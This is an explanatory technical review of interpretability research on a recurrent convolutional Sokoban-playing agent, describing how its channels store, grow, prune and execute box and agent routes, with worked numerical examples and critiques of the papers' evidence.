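L2H19 seems to mark squares from which the agent will go down, right or left, but the team left it unlabelled. It fits the definition of a combined path channel better than L2H25 does. The total of 59 could easily have been a few higher or lower. This matters for experiments that disable all path channels or all non-path channels at once, because their results depend on how the channels are classified.

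The next-action channels also lack a sharp boundary. The definition of a grid-next-action channel covers only the immediate next move, but the catalogue describes these channels as active on squares for "the next few moves". By that description, they overlap with the short-term agent-movement channels, which count as path channels.

The agent-movement label also covers two kinds of channel. L1H5 and L0H18 mark only upward moves that don't push a box. L1H29 marks all the agent's upward moves over roughly the next five to ten steps, including those that push a box. In the example where the box goes down and right, a down channel of the first kind would be active only at c1, and one of the second kind would be active at a2, b2 and c1.

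Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 unlabelled channels inconsistently. They call them "not very useful" in the catalogue, but write in the main text that the channels' activations are sometimes important and that the network appears to use them on harder levels. They are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next action almost perfectly. But a channel can predict the next action very well on average without being the only route to it, particularly if the exceptions occur in the rare difficult positions where the unlabelled channels matter most.

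None of this casts serious doubt on the single-direction labels. For the box-movement channels, the visual inspection and the regression agree. Editing activations according to the labels is a stronger test than either, and it usually changes the agent's move as expected.

### Several channels for the same direction

If one box-down channel can store every downward push, it is not obvious why the network has six. These are the 20 box-movement channels by direction and time horizon:

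| Direction | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H13, L2H6 | L0H24 |
| Down | L0H2, L1H17, L1H19 | L0H14, L0H20, L1H14 |
| Left | L0H31, L1H11, L1H27, L2H20 | L0H23 |
| Right | L0H9, L0H17, L1H13, L2H15 | L1H15, L2H9 |

Taufeeque and colleagues offer two reasons for the redundancy. The first is that it lets routes grow faster. Each convolution moves information only one square, so a route in a single layer can grow by one square per tick. If all three layers have a channel for the same direction, the route can advance one square in each layer, or up to three squares per tick.

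As evidence, they cite a 20×20 level on which the routes extend seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. A single layer could cover twelve squares in the twelve ticks of those four steps, so this would not require redundancy. The example supports the argument only if the figure's caption is right in placing it at the first tick of the second step, when the network has completed only four ticks. A single layer could then have added at most four squares, and the remaining distance must come from the other layers or from the encoder, whose filters already reach a few squares in each direction.

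The second reason is that boxes can cross the same square at different times. Suppose the agent will push one box down from c2 and later push a second box right from c2. If a box-down and a box-right channel are both active at c2, those two grids don't show which push comes first. Separate short-term and long-term channels provide some of this timing, because the network can hold the first push in a short-term box-down channel and the second in a long-term box-right channel. Short-term channels best predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels best predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

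These reasons explain much of the table, but not all of it. L1H17 and L1H19 are both short-term box-down channels in layer 1, so neither speed nor timing explains why the network has both. The team noted, with a question mark, that L1H19 may be a "follower" of other channels. Speed and timing also don't explain the pairs L1H11 and L1H27 (left), L0H9 and L0H17 (right), and the long-term L0H14 and L0H20 (down). In each of these three pairs, one channel is negative when active and the other positive. Perhaps both signs are useful to the gates that read them, or perhaps the network had more channels available in training than it needed.

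The second reason also fits boxes better than the agent. The agent crosses its own path far more often than boxes do, yet only one of the ten agent-movement channels, L2H21, is long-term. L2H21 marks distant moves to the right and contributes negatively to L2H26, the grid-next-action channel for "right". This helps remove squares that the agent will not reach for some time, so they do not affect the choice of the next move.

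## How the activations change over ticks and moves

The labels in the channel catalogue describe a route at a single moment. Recordings at successive ticks show how a route forms, and recordings over many moves show what happens to it as the agent carries it out. Most recordings from the start of a level come from the first network, whose cell state Bush's group read with probes. Those from later in play come from the second network, whose channels the FAR.AI team read directly.

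### Fifteen ticks before the first move

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the first network 15 extra ticks before the agent could act. At each tick, they applied their 1×1 probes to the cell state of layer 2 and compared the decoded moves with the moves the agent later made. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks, both for the agent's route and for the box pushes. It also rose in layers 0 and 1. (The paper plots the scores without listing them.)

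The correct labels stay the same during the wait, so the rise has to come from changes in the cell state. Bush and colleagues trained the probes only on activations from the last tick of a step, so scores at the first two ticks of each step may be lower just because the activations differ slightly at those ticks. This difference can't explain an improvement that continues from one step to the next.

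The F1 score at each tick measures how closely the decoded plan matches what the agent ends up doing. Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of how good the plan is, but the score would also rise if the network settled slowly on a bad route and the agent then followed it. The plans probably do get better, though, because thinking steps also raise the number of levels this network solves.

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues from the result that the agent isn't recalling routes that worked before, since a lookup wouldn't necessarily become more accurate with extra time. But a recurrent network might also take several ticks to settle on a remembered route, so the way the decoded routes change is more informative than the score alone.

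### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues built levels by hand and drew the probe's arrows after every tick or step to see routes form. They concentrated on box pushes because the agent's own routes often cross, which makes it hard to tell why a new arrow has appeared. They give five examples of each pattern.

In one level, new arrows extend a route from the bottom right box until it meets a second piece of route that has grown back from the top right target.

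When a route grows from a target, its arrows still point towards the target but appear in the opposite order. If the agent has to push a box right along a row to column 6, the arrow in column 5 appears first, then the one in column 4, and so on back to the box. In one recorded level, a route grows in this way from the lower right target and reaches the lower right box by the fifth tick. (The paper's main text swaps its illustrations of forward and backward growth, but the captions are correct.)

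Several routes can grow during the same tick. In another level, for example, two routes extend backward from the two topmost targets at the second tick. Convolutions make this easy because they act on every square at once, whereas a standard search program extends one position at a time.

Routes also grow from both ends in the second network, where they are visible without a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. They plotted the sum of the activations of L1H17 (box-down) and L1H13 (box-right) at successive ticks. Parts of both routes are visible at tick 1 of the first step, because the encoder activates a few squares around the box and the target. These parts then grow towards each other. Four ticks later, at tick 2 of the second step, one direction dominates at the box's square.

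### Routes that disappear

Some of the first routes to appear in Bush's recordings would not work. In one level, the decoded arrows first send the upper left box to the central target by a short route that leads down into a corridor and then right along it. But once the box was in the corridor, the agent couldn't get to its left side to push it right, and the box would cut the agent off from the lower left box and its target. Over the following ticks, the arrows disappear from the corridor and a longer route that avoids it replaces them.

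Two routes can also conflict. In another level, the arrows lead both the upper left and lower left boxes to the leftmost target for the first three ticks, but the upper left box can't reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower left box's route switches to one of the targets at the top, which leaves the leftmost target for the upper left box.

Bush and colleagues describe these changes as the agent realising that its plan is infeasible. The recordings show that the short route appears first and its replacement afterwards, but they don't show what removed the short route. The recordings would look the same if part of the network predicted that the box would block the corridor, or if the network had learned a response to boxes at corridor entrances that takes a few ticks longer to act than its response to a nearby target.

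Bush and colleagues don't report how often an unworkable route survives. They chose the levels to illustrate each pattern, and five examples are too few to estimate a rate. They did examine the errors in 18 positions where at least one layer contained a complete solution to the level. The box routes had fewer errors than the agent's routes, where most errors were in the parts the agent walks without pushing a box. The network almost always corrected these errors in later steps. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first connects boxes to targets and then adds the agent's walking where needed.

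### Walls that appear or vanish

In ordinary Sokoban, the walls never change during a level. To test whether a route that has already formed can still adapt, Bush and colleagues took five levels and added a wall after the first step that blocked one box's decoded route. In all five, a new route formed over the next few steps. In one level, the central box's original route went straight down to its target, and its new route went right, down, left and then up.

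They then did the reverse in five other levels and removed a wall to open a shorter route:

| Wall removed after | Old route | New shortest route | Did the decoded route change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Straight right | Yes |
| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |
| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | Up and around the wall | Shorter route through the gap | No |
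| Step 1 | Around the wall | Straight down | Yes |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives to them. Both failures occurred when a wall was removed after step 2 or 3, when a route has had longer to form. This fits the conjecture, but five levels are too few to establish a pattern. A network that revised a route only when something blocked it would give the same results, because a new wall makes the old route impossible, while removing a wall leaves it usable and only a few steps longer than the new one.

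The probes also decoded connected routes in levels with five or six boxes and in levels with no agent. Neither kind of level occurs in training, so the network is unlikely to be simply recalling complete solutions. In some of the levels without an agent, a route formed and then disappeared many steps later. Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### The corridor test

If routes grow square by square, longer routes should take more ticks to form. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels that contain a corridor with one entrance. A target is at the entrance with a box next to it, and the agent starts next to that box. A second box and target are at the corridor's far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push the first box out of the way instead.

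The levels come from eight designs, each made with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, then reflected and rotated. The table shows how many thinking steps the first network needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length. The last column adds the three ticks that the network always runs before a move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Total ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
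| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's text once gives the second length as 4, but the design has 6. It also counts 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in eight orientations make 64.)

Each additional step of computation thus corresponds to four more squares of corridor, or about 1.3 squares per tick. This rate is rough because the test counts whole steps and uses a single threshold of one half. It is below the maximum of three squares per tick that the convolutions allow.

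The longer delays suggest that the network traces the corridor itself. If it only had to detect the second box, one step would be enough for every corridor length. The three layers can pass information nine squares in one step, and any two squares on an 8×8 board are at most seven squares apart, counting diagonal moves. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on the board, so its ends are much closer in a straight line than along the corridor.

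The decoded routes support this. In five levels with 14-square corridors, the arrows at the third tick lead the agent straight into the first box, which would push the box onto the target and seal the corridor. During the thinking steps, the agent's decoded route grows back from the far end of the corridor towards the entrance. After the route reaches the entrance, the arrows near the agent change, and the agent pushes the first box out of the way. The agent solves all five levels with five thinking steps but none without them.

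A chain of learned local rules could also take longer in longer corridors. The recordings show that the intermediate results of any such chain are future moves. They don't show the network comparing several complete plans, and the corridor levels don't require it to, since there is only one way to reach the second box.

### Extra time during play

The second network also gets extra ticks when the agent walks in circles. Most of these cycles start early, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report a mean start of step 8.3 in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, so some begin much later. Extra thinking time can remove later cycles too. In the experiment described earlier, 82% of the cycles disappeared when the network was given N thinking steps in place of an N-step cycle. The paper also found that the decoded plan changes faster while the agent is walking in circles than at other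 times.

The plan is therefore still changing while the agent circles, as it is during the thinking steps in the first network. Once the agent starts moving boxes, the plan also has to change because each move makes part of the stored route obsolete and brings later moves closer.

### Which channels predict which moves

To test how far ahead each channel looks, Taufeeque and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the event happens has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The curve in question plots the share of events detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold for "active" varies.)

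Suppose a box-right channel has activations of 0.7 and 0.4 on two squares from which a box will go right, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on three squares from which no box will go right. Taking one square from each group gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The 0.7 is higher than all three values in the second group, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A channel that is negative when active needs its sign reversed first.

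The calculation needs no trained probe or fixed threshold. Repeating it for moves one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on gives a curve over time for each group of channels.

The curves support the time horizons given earlier. Short-term path channels have a high AUC up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels have a high AUC from there to the end of the episode. The next-action channels reach nearly 100%, but only for the next move.

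A high AUC is easier to get than a high F1 score. If a box will leave only one of 100 squares, an AUC of 0.95 still means that about five other squares have higher activations on average. Walls can also raise the AUC. On a board where 60 of every 100 squares without a push are walls, a channel that only separated floor from wall would have an AUC of 0.8, because its activation on a push square would be higher than on every wall and equal to that on the other floor squares.

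The differences between the groups are therefore better evidence than the height of any one curve. A channel that responded only to walls would predict near and distant moves about equally well, so a response to walls would not explain why one group predicts best below 10 steps and another above 10. Taufeeque and colleagues later used the same contrast to label channels automatically, counting a channel as long-term only if it predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move.

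### Two boxes that cross the same square

The long-term channels let the network store two pushes from the same square. To see how the later push takes over, Taufeeque and colleagues collected such cases from the second network and aligned them so that the first push happens at time 0. They then averaged the activations at the shared square before and after the first push.

The long-term channel for the second direction becomes active well before time 0. The short-term channel for the same direction stays inactive until the first push has happened, and then becomes active while the long-term channel fades. If the agent will push one box right from c2 and later push another down from there, these are the main channels:

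| Channel at c2 | Before the push right | After the push right |
|---|---|---|
| L0H9, short-term box-right | Active | Inactive |
| L0H14, long-term box-down | Active | Fading |
| L1H17, short-term box-down | Held inactive | Active |

(All three channels are negative when active, so the table leaves out the signs.)

To find out what suppresses L1H17, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much other channels contribute to its gates. L0H14 contributes to the output gate o both before and after the first push. But L0H9 makes a large negative contribution to gate j, which sets how much new content enters the memory, and this keeps the downward push out of L1H17 until the push to the right has happened.

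This example of the same process uses invented numbers and ignores the signs of the channels and anything already in memory. The gate j applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to the sum of its inputs. Suppose the waiting push contributes +1 to this sum and L0H9 contributes −4, with i = 0.9 and o = 0.8.

Before the first push:

j = sigmoid(1 − 4) ≈ 0.05

h = 0.8 × tanh(0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.04

After the first push, L0H9 contributes nothing:

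j = sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73

h = 0.8 × tanh(0.9 × 0.73) ≈ 0.46

Gate i supplies the same content in both cases. The short-term channel changes from nearly inactive to clearly active only because gate j opens.

This arrangement puts the two pushes in order without counting the steps until the second, because carrying out the first push removes the block. The delay can therefore be any length, as long as the long-term channel keeps its activation.

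The account is incomplete. Part of the signal that enters L1H17 after the first push comes from L0H2, which is itself a short-term box-down channel, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't trace how the push reaches L0H2. Their measurements show what each channel adds to the gate, but removing L0H9's contribution in these cases would test more directly whether it alone holds back the second push.

For every direction except up, the long-term activation decreases after the first push. This matches the team's description of L0H24, the only long-term box-up channel. The network therefore appears to copy upward pushes into the short-term channels rather than move them there. This does no obvious harm, because the competition over the next push happens in the short-term channels, but it makes L0H24 less useful for telling distant pushes from imminent ones.

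The transfer also doesn't explain how the network chooses between boxes that don't share a square. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box and then returns to the first, which shortens its route. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain how or when the network switches between boxes.

### Erasing executed moves

L0H9 becomes inactive at c2 after the first push because the next observation erases that push from the route. This observation enters the network through the encoder at tick 0 of the next step. Some of the filters that process it for the path channels detect the agent, a box or a target. Many of these filters contribute with the opposite sign to the channel's plan activation, so they cancel it wherever they respond.

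Suppose a box is at d2, the agent is at d1 and the target is at d4. The box-right channel L1H13 marks d2 and d3 with positive activations. After the agent pushes right, it is at d2 and the box is at d3. The mark at d2 is then out of date, but the one at d3 is still needed.

After a push, the agent always stands on the square that the box just left. A filter that responds to the agent and contributes negatively at the agent's square therefore removes only the mark that is now out of date. The network needs just the agent's new position to do this, not a record of which move the agent made. As the agent pushes the box along, the same filter clears the box's route one square at a time.

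Once cleared, the mark at d2 could return, because routes grow backward as well as forward and the activation at d3 could spread back. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the encoder contributes negatively to L1H13 at the agent's square and at the square to the left of the box. Both squares are d2 in this example, so the negative contribution stops the route from growing back behind the box.

The agent also walks across squares from which it will push a box later. A filter that detects only the agent would respond to this in the same way as to a completed push, weakening a mark that the network still needs. The long-term channels or the neighbouring squares of the route could restore the mark after the agent moves on, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't examine this case.

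### The three ticks of a step

The network derives the next move from the route in the same order within each step. At tick 0, the new observation arrives and channel L2H27 marks the agent's position. At tick 1, the grid-next-action channel for the next move becomes strongly active at the agent's square. At tick 2, the matching pooled-next-action channel is active across the whole board, and the network's final stage uses it to choose the move.

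L2H27 has two roles in this sequence. The catalogue lists it as the pooled-next-action channel for "left", which is correct at tick 2. At tick 0, it is negative at the agent's square and positive on squares above and to the left of it, whatever the next move will be, and this helps the grid-next-action channels pick out the agent's square. Because a channel's label can depend on the tick, Taufeeque and colleagues used middle-tick activations when they searched automatically for grid-next-action channels, and last-tick activations for all the others.

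## What the weights show about how plans grow

Recordings show that routes grow square by square, but not what causes the growth. The cause must be in the weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the weights connect one path channel to another in the second network.

### From channel labels to readable weights

Each gate reads 64 hidden-state channels, 32 from its own layer and 32 from the layer that feeds it. It has a 3×3 kernel of weights for each pair of input and output channels. With four gates, 32 output channels per layer and three layers, the network has 4 × 32 × 64 × 3 = 24,576 of these kernels.

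Suppose a 3×3 kernel connecting two channels has a large positive weight in its left-hand position and weights near zero elsewhere. Without labels for what the channels represent, we can tell only that the output at each square rises with the input at the square to its left. If both channels mark squares from which a box will go right, the kernel encodes a rule of the game: a box pushed right off one square arrives at the next, so the next square belongs to the route too. The labels have to include each channel's sign and shift, because reversing the sign or shifting the channel by one square changes what the kernel means.

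To find the kernels that matter for a given gate, Taufeeque and colleagues ranked the input channels by the largest amount that each one adds at any square. They also used the gate ablations described earlier to simplify the equations. The loss was 21.3% for the cell state c and 2.7% for the forget gate f, against 100% for i, j, o or h, so they treat what remains of the old memory as a constant, μ:

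h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

The kernels that feed i, j and o therefore largely determine where activation appears next. This is a fairly rough approximation, because a loss of 21.3% is not negligible and the ablation replaces c only once per step, which leaves the memory between ticks within a step in place. The forget gate is also important for choosing the next move.

### Where routes start

The encoder's two 4×4 convolutions and the 3×3 convolution that each gate applies to their output are all linear, so they are equivalent to a single convolution. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied out the weights to get one 9×9 kernel from the picture to each gate (4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and 7 + 3 − 1 = 9). These kernels take colours as input, and each kind of object has its own colour, so a strong green weight, for example, detects the agent.

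The combined kernels for the box-movement channels in layer 0 start the routes. A box or the agent activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares behind it. If a box is at d2 and a target at d8, the kernel for a box-right channel starts one segment that runs right from the box and another that runs left from the target. A 9×9 kernel reaches about four squares each way, so other weights have to connect segments that start further apart. Not every channel has both kinds of segment. For example, the output gate of L0H17, also a box-right channel, responds to boxes and the agent but not to targets.

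### Straight extension and turns

If a route continues after a push to the right, its next mark must be on the square to the right, for whichever direction the box moves from there. The same reasoning works backward, because a box that has to leave a square it hasn't reached yet must first be pushed there from a neighbouring square.

Separate linear plan-extension kernels carry activation forward and backward along a channel's direction. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel's large weight is on the left neighbour, and the backward kernel's is on the right neighbour. Routes can therefore grow from a box towards a target and from a target towards a box in the same tick.

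Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. In the earlier example, a box goes down from b2 and c2, then right from d2 and d3. The turn kernel from box-down to box-right activates d2 in the box-right channel because c2, the square above it, is active in the box-down channel. A single turn kernel handles both forward and backward growth. To grow a route back from the target when the box goes right and then down, the same kernel must activate a square in the box-right channel whose right neighbour is active in the box-down channel.

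The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a route tends to continue straight. The weaker activation in other directions matters only when straight growth stops. Taufeeque and colleagues write in their conference slides that the network first extends a route along each direction, then adds turns near walls or near squares on a perpendicular route.

Turning a box usually requires the agent to walk around it. A kernel between two box channels has no input for the agent's position, so it can't by itself exclude turns where the agent lacks the room to do this. Other weights must remove those turns, as happened in the corridor in Bush's recordings.

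These patterns are averages over all the channels for a direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the individual kernels between box-down channels, corrected for shifts, many matched the averaged pattern but most did not. Layers 0 and 1 each have three box-down channels, so with four gates, 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 kernels connect layer 0's box-down channels to layer 1's.

Some of the mismatch is expected, because several box-down channels are negative when active, which reverses the sign of the weights needed to extend a route, and because the gates use their inputs differently. But a few strong kernels could also produce a clean average even if most kernels do something else. The averages therefore show what the channels tend to do as a group, and an individual channel may contribute little to that pattern.

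In the second network, routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets, though only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The kernels also don't account for this, because routes would spread in all directions if every active square just passed its activation on. Taufeeque and colleagues list this among the behaviours they can't yet explain.

### Stopping at the end of a route

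An extension kernel adds activation to the next square whether or not the route should continue. Suppose a box-right channel marks d2 and d3, and the target is at d4. The forward kernel adds activation at d4, where the box should stay, and the backward kernel adds it at d1, although the box starts at d2.

Negative contributions stop a route from growing past its box and target. Taufeeque and colleagues traced them for L1H13, a box-right channel that receives input from L0H17. When they applied the forward and backward extension kernels to a finished route in L0H17, the result spilled over near the box and onto the target. The encoder and the target channels of layer 0 remove this spillover by contributing negative amounts to L1H13's output gate at those places. Similar contributions stop routes at walls and beside other boxes. The same encoder kernels also supply the negative contributions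 that erase executed moves, so a push both clears the last mark and moves the point where backward growth has to stop.

### Selecting one direction

A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, but routes for several directions can reach the same square. The weights between the short-term box-movement channels resolve this conflict. On average, each channel adds to channels for its own direction and subtracts from channels for other directions at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

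A small example with invented weights shows how a slight advantage becomes decisive. Two channels, "down" and "right", have activations of 0.50 and 0.46 at a square. At each update, each channel keeps its own value and loses half of the other's:

| Update | Down | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.128 | −0.008 | 0.135 |

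The difference grows by half at each update while the total shrinks by half, so "right" disappears after three updates. In the real network, the gates' sigmoid function sharpens the contrast further, and extension from neighbouring squares keeps the winning direction's activation high.

If two routes are equally strong, the sizes of the weights decide between them. The box-down channels reinforce themselves with a larger average weight than the box-right channels do. In other cases, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the outcome depends on which route connects to the target first. This favours short routes without the network having to measure their length.

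Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can keep later pushes from the same square.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on the level described earlier, which has two equally good routes. Normally, one route suppresses the other during the second and third steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

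The test shows that the network needs these kernels to settle on one route in that level. The reason is less clear, because the kernels between the two groups of channels also contain the turn weights, which the test removed too. Setting only the weights for the same square to zero would separate suppression from turning. A single hand-built level also doesn't show how often the network uses this mechanism to choose between routes in ordinary play.

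The network sometimes chooses a different route when the agent starts one square away or an obstacle has a slightly different shape, for no reason that Taufeeque and colleagues can see. A winner-takes-all mechanism could contribute by amplifying small differences, but it would not explain where those differences come from.

### Backtracking from a wall

The extension kernels can also remove a route. They multiply activations by a weight, so they carry negative values from square to square in the same way as positive ones. The backward kernel carries a negative activation from the end of a route towards the start, and the forward kernel carries one from the start towards the end.

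A corridor with invented weights illustrates this. It has five floor squares in a row, with a wall to the right of square 5. The box is at square 1, and the only channel is box-right. At each update, a square's new value is its left neighbour's value plus twice its right neighbour's value, limited to the range from −1 to 1. For square 1, the box supplies a constant input of 1 in place of a left neighbour's value. When activation reaches the wall square, that square's value becomes −1 and stays at −1.

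| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The route grows by one square per update until it reaches the wall, and the negative value then travels back at the same speed. At update 6, square 5 receives 1 from the left and 2 × (−1) from the right, for a total of −1. If another channel has a different direction at square 1, that direction has no competition there after update 10.

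The result depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their signs. If both neighbours had a weight of 1, the positive input from the left would cancel the negative input from the right, so square 5 would fall to 0 and the erasure would stop there.

In the second network, the output gate, o, produces the negative value. When the route reaches a wall square, gate i adds positive content to the memory there, as it does on the rest of the route. But o is strongly negative on wall squares, so h = o · tanh(c) becomes negative. For example, with c = 0.9 and o = −0.8, h is about −0.57. The output gate in the networks that Guez and colleagues trained can't be negative, so those networks would need another way to reverse the sign.

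Taufeeque and colleagues traced a route on a 20×20 level with three decision points, labeled D1, D2 and D3. The route grows back from the target to D1, where it can continue up or turn left. Because the route grows backward, going up from D1 activates a box-down channel and turning left activates a box-right channel. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so the box-down channel wins and the route continues up to a wall at D2. It turns there and grows along L2H9, a long-term box-right channel, until it hits another wall at D3.

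By the sixth step, L2H9 is negative at D3. The forward extension kernel carries the negative values back towards D2, which weakens the box-down activation at D1. Twelve ticks later, L2H9 contains a valid route. When the researchers made the activation at D3 positive by taking its absolute value, the route at the same tick still ran through the wall.

Across 512 levels, the same intervention of forcing negative squares to be positive prevented the network from pruning a route in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. Winner-takes-all weights may account for part of the gap. They act only among the short-term channels, so a rival direction can also suppress a short-term route even if no negative value travels back from the route's end.

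Changing −0.6 to +0.6 both blocks the negative signal and adds positive activation that can spread along the route and sustain it. Some of the affected routes might therefore have persisted only because of the added activation. Setting the squares to zero would give a cleaner estimate of how much the network relies on negative values. Still, the high figure for long-term channels makes it unlikely that the 20×20 level was an isolated case.

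### From the box's route to the next move

The box-movement channels specify where the boxes should go, but the network's final stage has to choose a move for the agent. The network first copies the box pattern into the agent channels with a shift. To push a box down off a square, the agent has to stand on the square above, so the kernels from L1H17 (box-down) to L1H18 (agent-down) shift the pattern one square up. If L1H17 marks b2 and c2, L1H18 marks a2 and b2.

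These kernels also change the sign, because L1H17 is negative when active and L1H18 is positive. The weights to gates i and o are positive, so a negative input makes both gates negative, and their product in the formula for h is positive. The weights to j and f are negative, so a negative input gives a positive total, which these gates need to open because they use the sigmoid function and can't go below zero. Weights of the opposite sign in the lower corners of the kernels help select one route when several run side by side.

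Copying the box's route gives only the moves in which the agent pushes. The agent also has to walk to the box, and from one side of it to another. For these walks, the agent-movement channels have their own linear extension kernels, which work forward and backward like the box kernels. Stopping signals at the agent's square and at the boxes limit how far these kernels extend a path.

The next step extracts a single move from the route. The four grid-next-action (GNA) channels copy activations from the agent-movement channels, and some of their gates subtract a box-movement channel from an agent-movement channel. When the agent is about to push a box straight down twice, the agent-down channel marks a2 and b2, and the box-down channel marks b2 and c2. The subtraction cancels b2 and makes c2 negative, so only a2, the agent's own square, stays positive.

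This subtraction isn't enough if the agent will also walk down somewhere else. In the earlier example, the agent later goes down from c1 without pushing a box, and the subtraction would leave that square active too. The mark that L2H27 places at the agent's position during tick 0 helps exclude such squares. It adds to all four GNA channels at the agent's square, mainly through the forget gate. The agent-movement channels for each direction then subtract from the GNA channels for the other three directions.

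Where the forget gate f is open, the cell state accumulates activation from one tick to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues found f to be important only here. Ablating f may have had so little effect because the ablation replaced the gate only at the first tick of a step.

Finally, max-pooling takes the highest value in each GNA channel and copies it across the board into the matching pooled-next-action (PNA) channel. The final fully connected stage combines the values in the four PNA channels to produce the move. For a downward push, the chain is L1H17, L1H18, L2H4 (GNA) and L2H8 (PNA), followed by the move down. L2H4 and L2H8 are the catalogue's next-action channels for that direction, and other path channels also contribute to them.

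### Replacing the final stage on larger boards

If local kernels build the routes, they should also work on boards larger than the training boards. The network's fully connected final stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe in 2024.

The probe predicts the next move at each square from that square's 32 hidden-state values in layer 2. It then combines the predictions across the board using their mean, their maximum and the proportion of squares with a positive prediction. The probe has 4 × 32 = 128 weights for the four moves, three weights for combining the squares and four constants, for a total of 135 parameters instead of about 0.8 million. Training put most of the combining weight on the mean (1.21, against 0.21 for the proportion and −0.06 for the maximum). The large weight on the mean is consistent with the PNA channels, which hold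 the next move at every square.

The substitute agreed with the original final stage on 83% of moves in its training data. Taufeeque and colleagues reported its accuracy as 77.9% in their later paper. By either figure, it differs from the trained network on about one move in five, so a failure on a larger board doesn't show that the convolutional layers lacked a correct route.

With the probe in place, the network attempted levels from a public collection, with a time limit of 1,000 steps. Many of the levels were made for human players and had more than four boxes.

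| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 59 of 480 | 12% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 180 of 482 | 37% |

The network also failed most of the small levels, so size is evidently not the only difficulty. It never saw a board larger than 10×10 in training, yet it solved a 13×17 level, although it needed 128 thinking steps to do so.

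### Why long routes fade

The network fails on some larger levels that are easy for people. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a zig-zag level with winding alleys that can be made any size. The network solves it on boards up to 15×15 and fails on all larger ones. It also solves the 20×20 backtracking level but fails on 30×30 and 40×40 versions of the same design.

On a 40×40 board, the activations in the box-movement channels weaken as the route gets longer, and the route can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, where stronger weights would have helped little.

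The researchers multiplied the weights of all kernels that read the hidden state by 1.2 and left the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network solved the zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40, and the activations persisted over longer distances. The change only strengthens the connections through which routes grow, without adding information about the levels, so its success supports the claim that these connections had limited the length of the routes.

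A simplified calculation shows why a small factor can have such a large effect. Suppose activation keeps 80% of its strength with each square. After 15 squares, 0.8^15, or about 4%, remains. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 0.96 per square, and 54% remains after the same distance. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so activation grows with distance until the gates limit it, and weak or mistaken routes grow too. (The 80% is invented, and the calculation leaves out the gates and the inputs from other channels.)

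The paper's main text gives the factor needed for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives it as 1.2. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it includes a recording with a factor of 1.4 in which the route gets stuck in a loop and can't backtrack, while the activations of other squares change rapidly from step to step. Even with a factor of 1.2, routes fade again on much larger boards.

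Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The second result is somewhat surprising if the path channels hold the routes. One possible reason is that some signals that stop routes come from other channels, such as those that mark targets, so strengthening only the path channels' kernels could upset the balance between extending a route and stopping it.

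## Ablating and editing the channels

To test whether the stored routes determine the agent's moves, both groups changed activations while the agent played. If the agent depends on a route stored in a channel, erasing that channel's memory should make the agent fail more levels, and writing a different route into the channel should make the agent go a different way.

### Erasing memory

In the earlier ablation, setting the hidden state h to its average value left the second network unable to solve any levels. But the network never reaches an all-average state in play, so the failure could come from the unusual state as much as from the missing information. Taufeeque and colleagues used a gentler ablation to find which channels hold information for more than one step.

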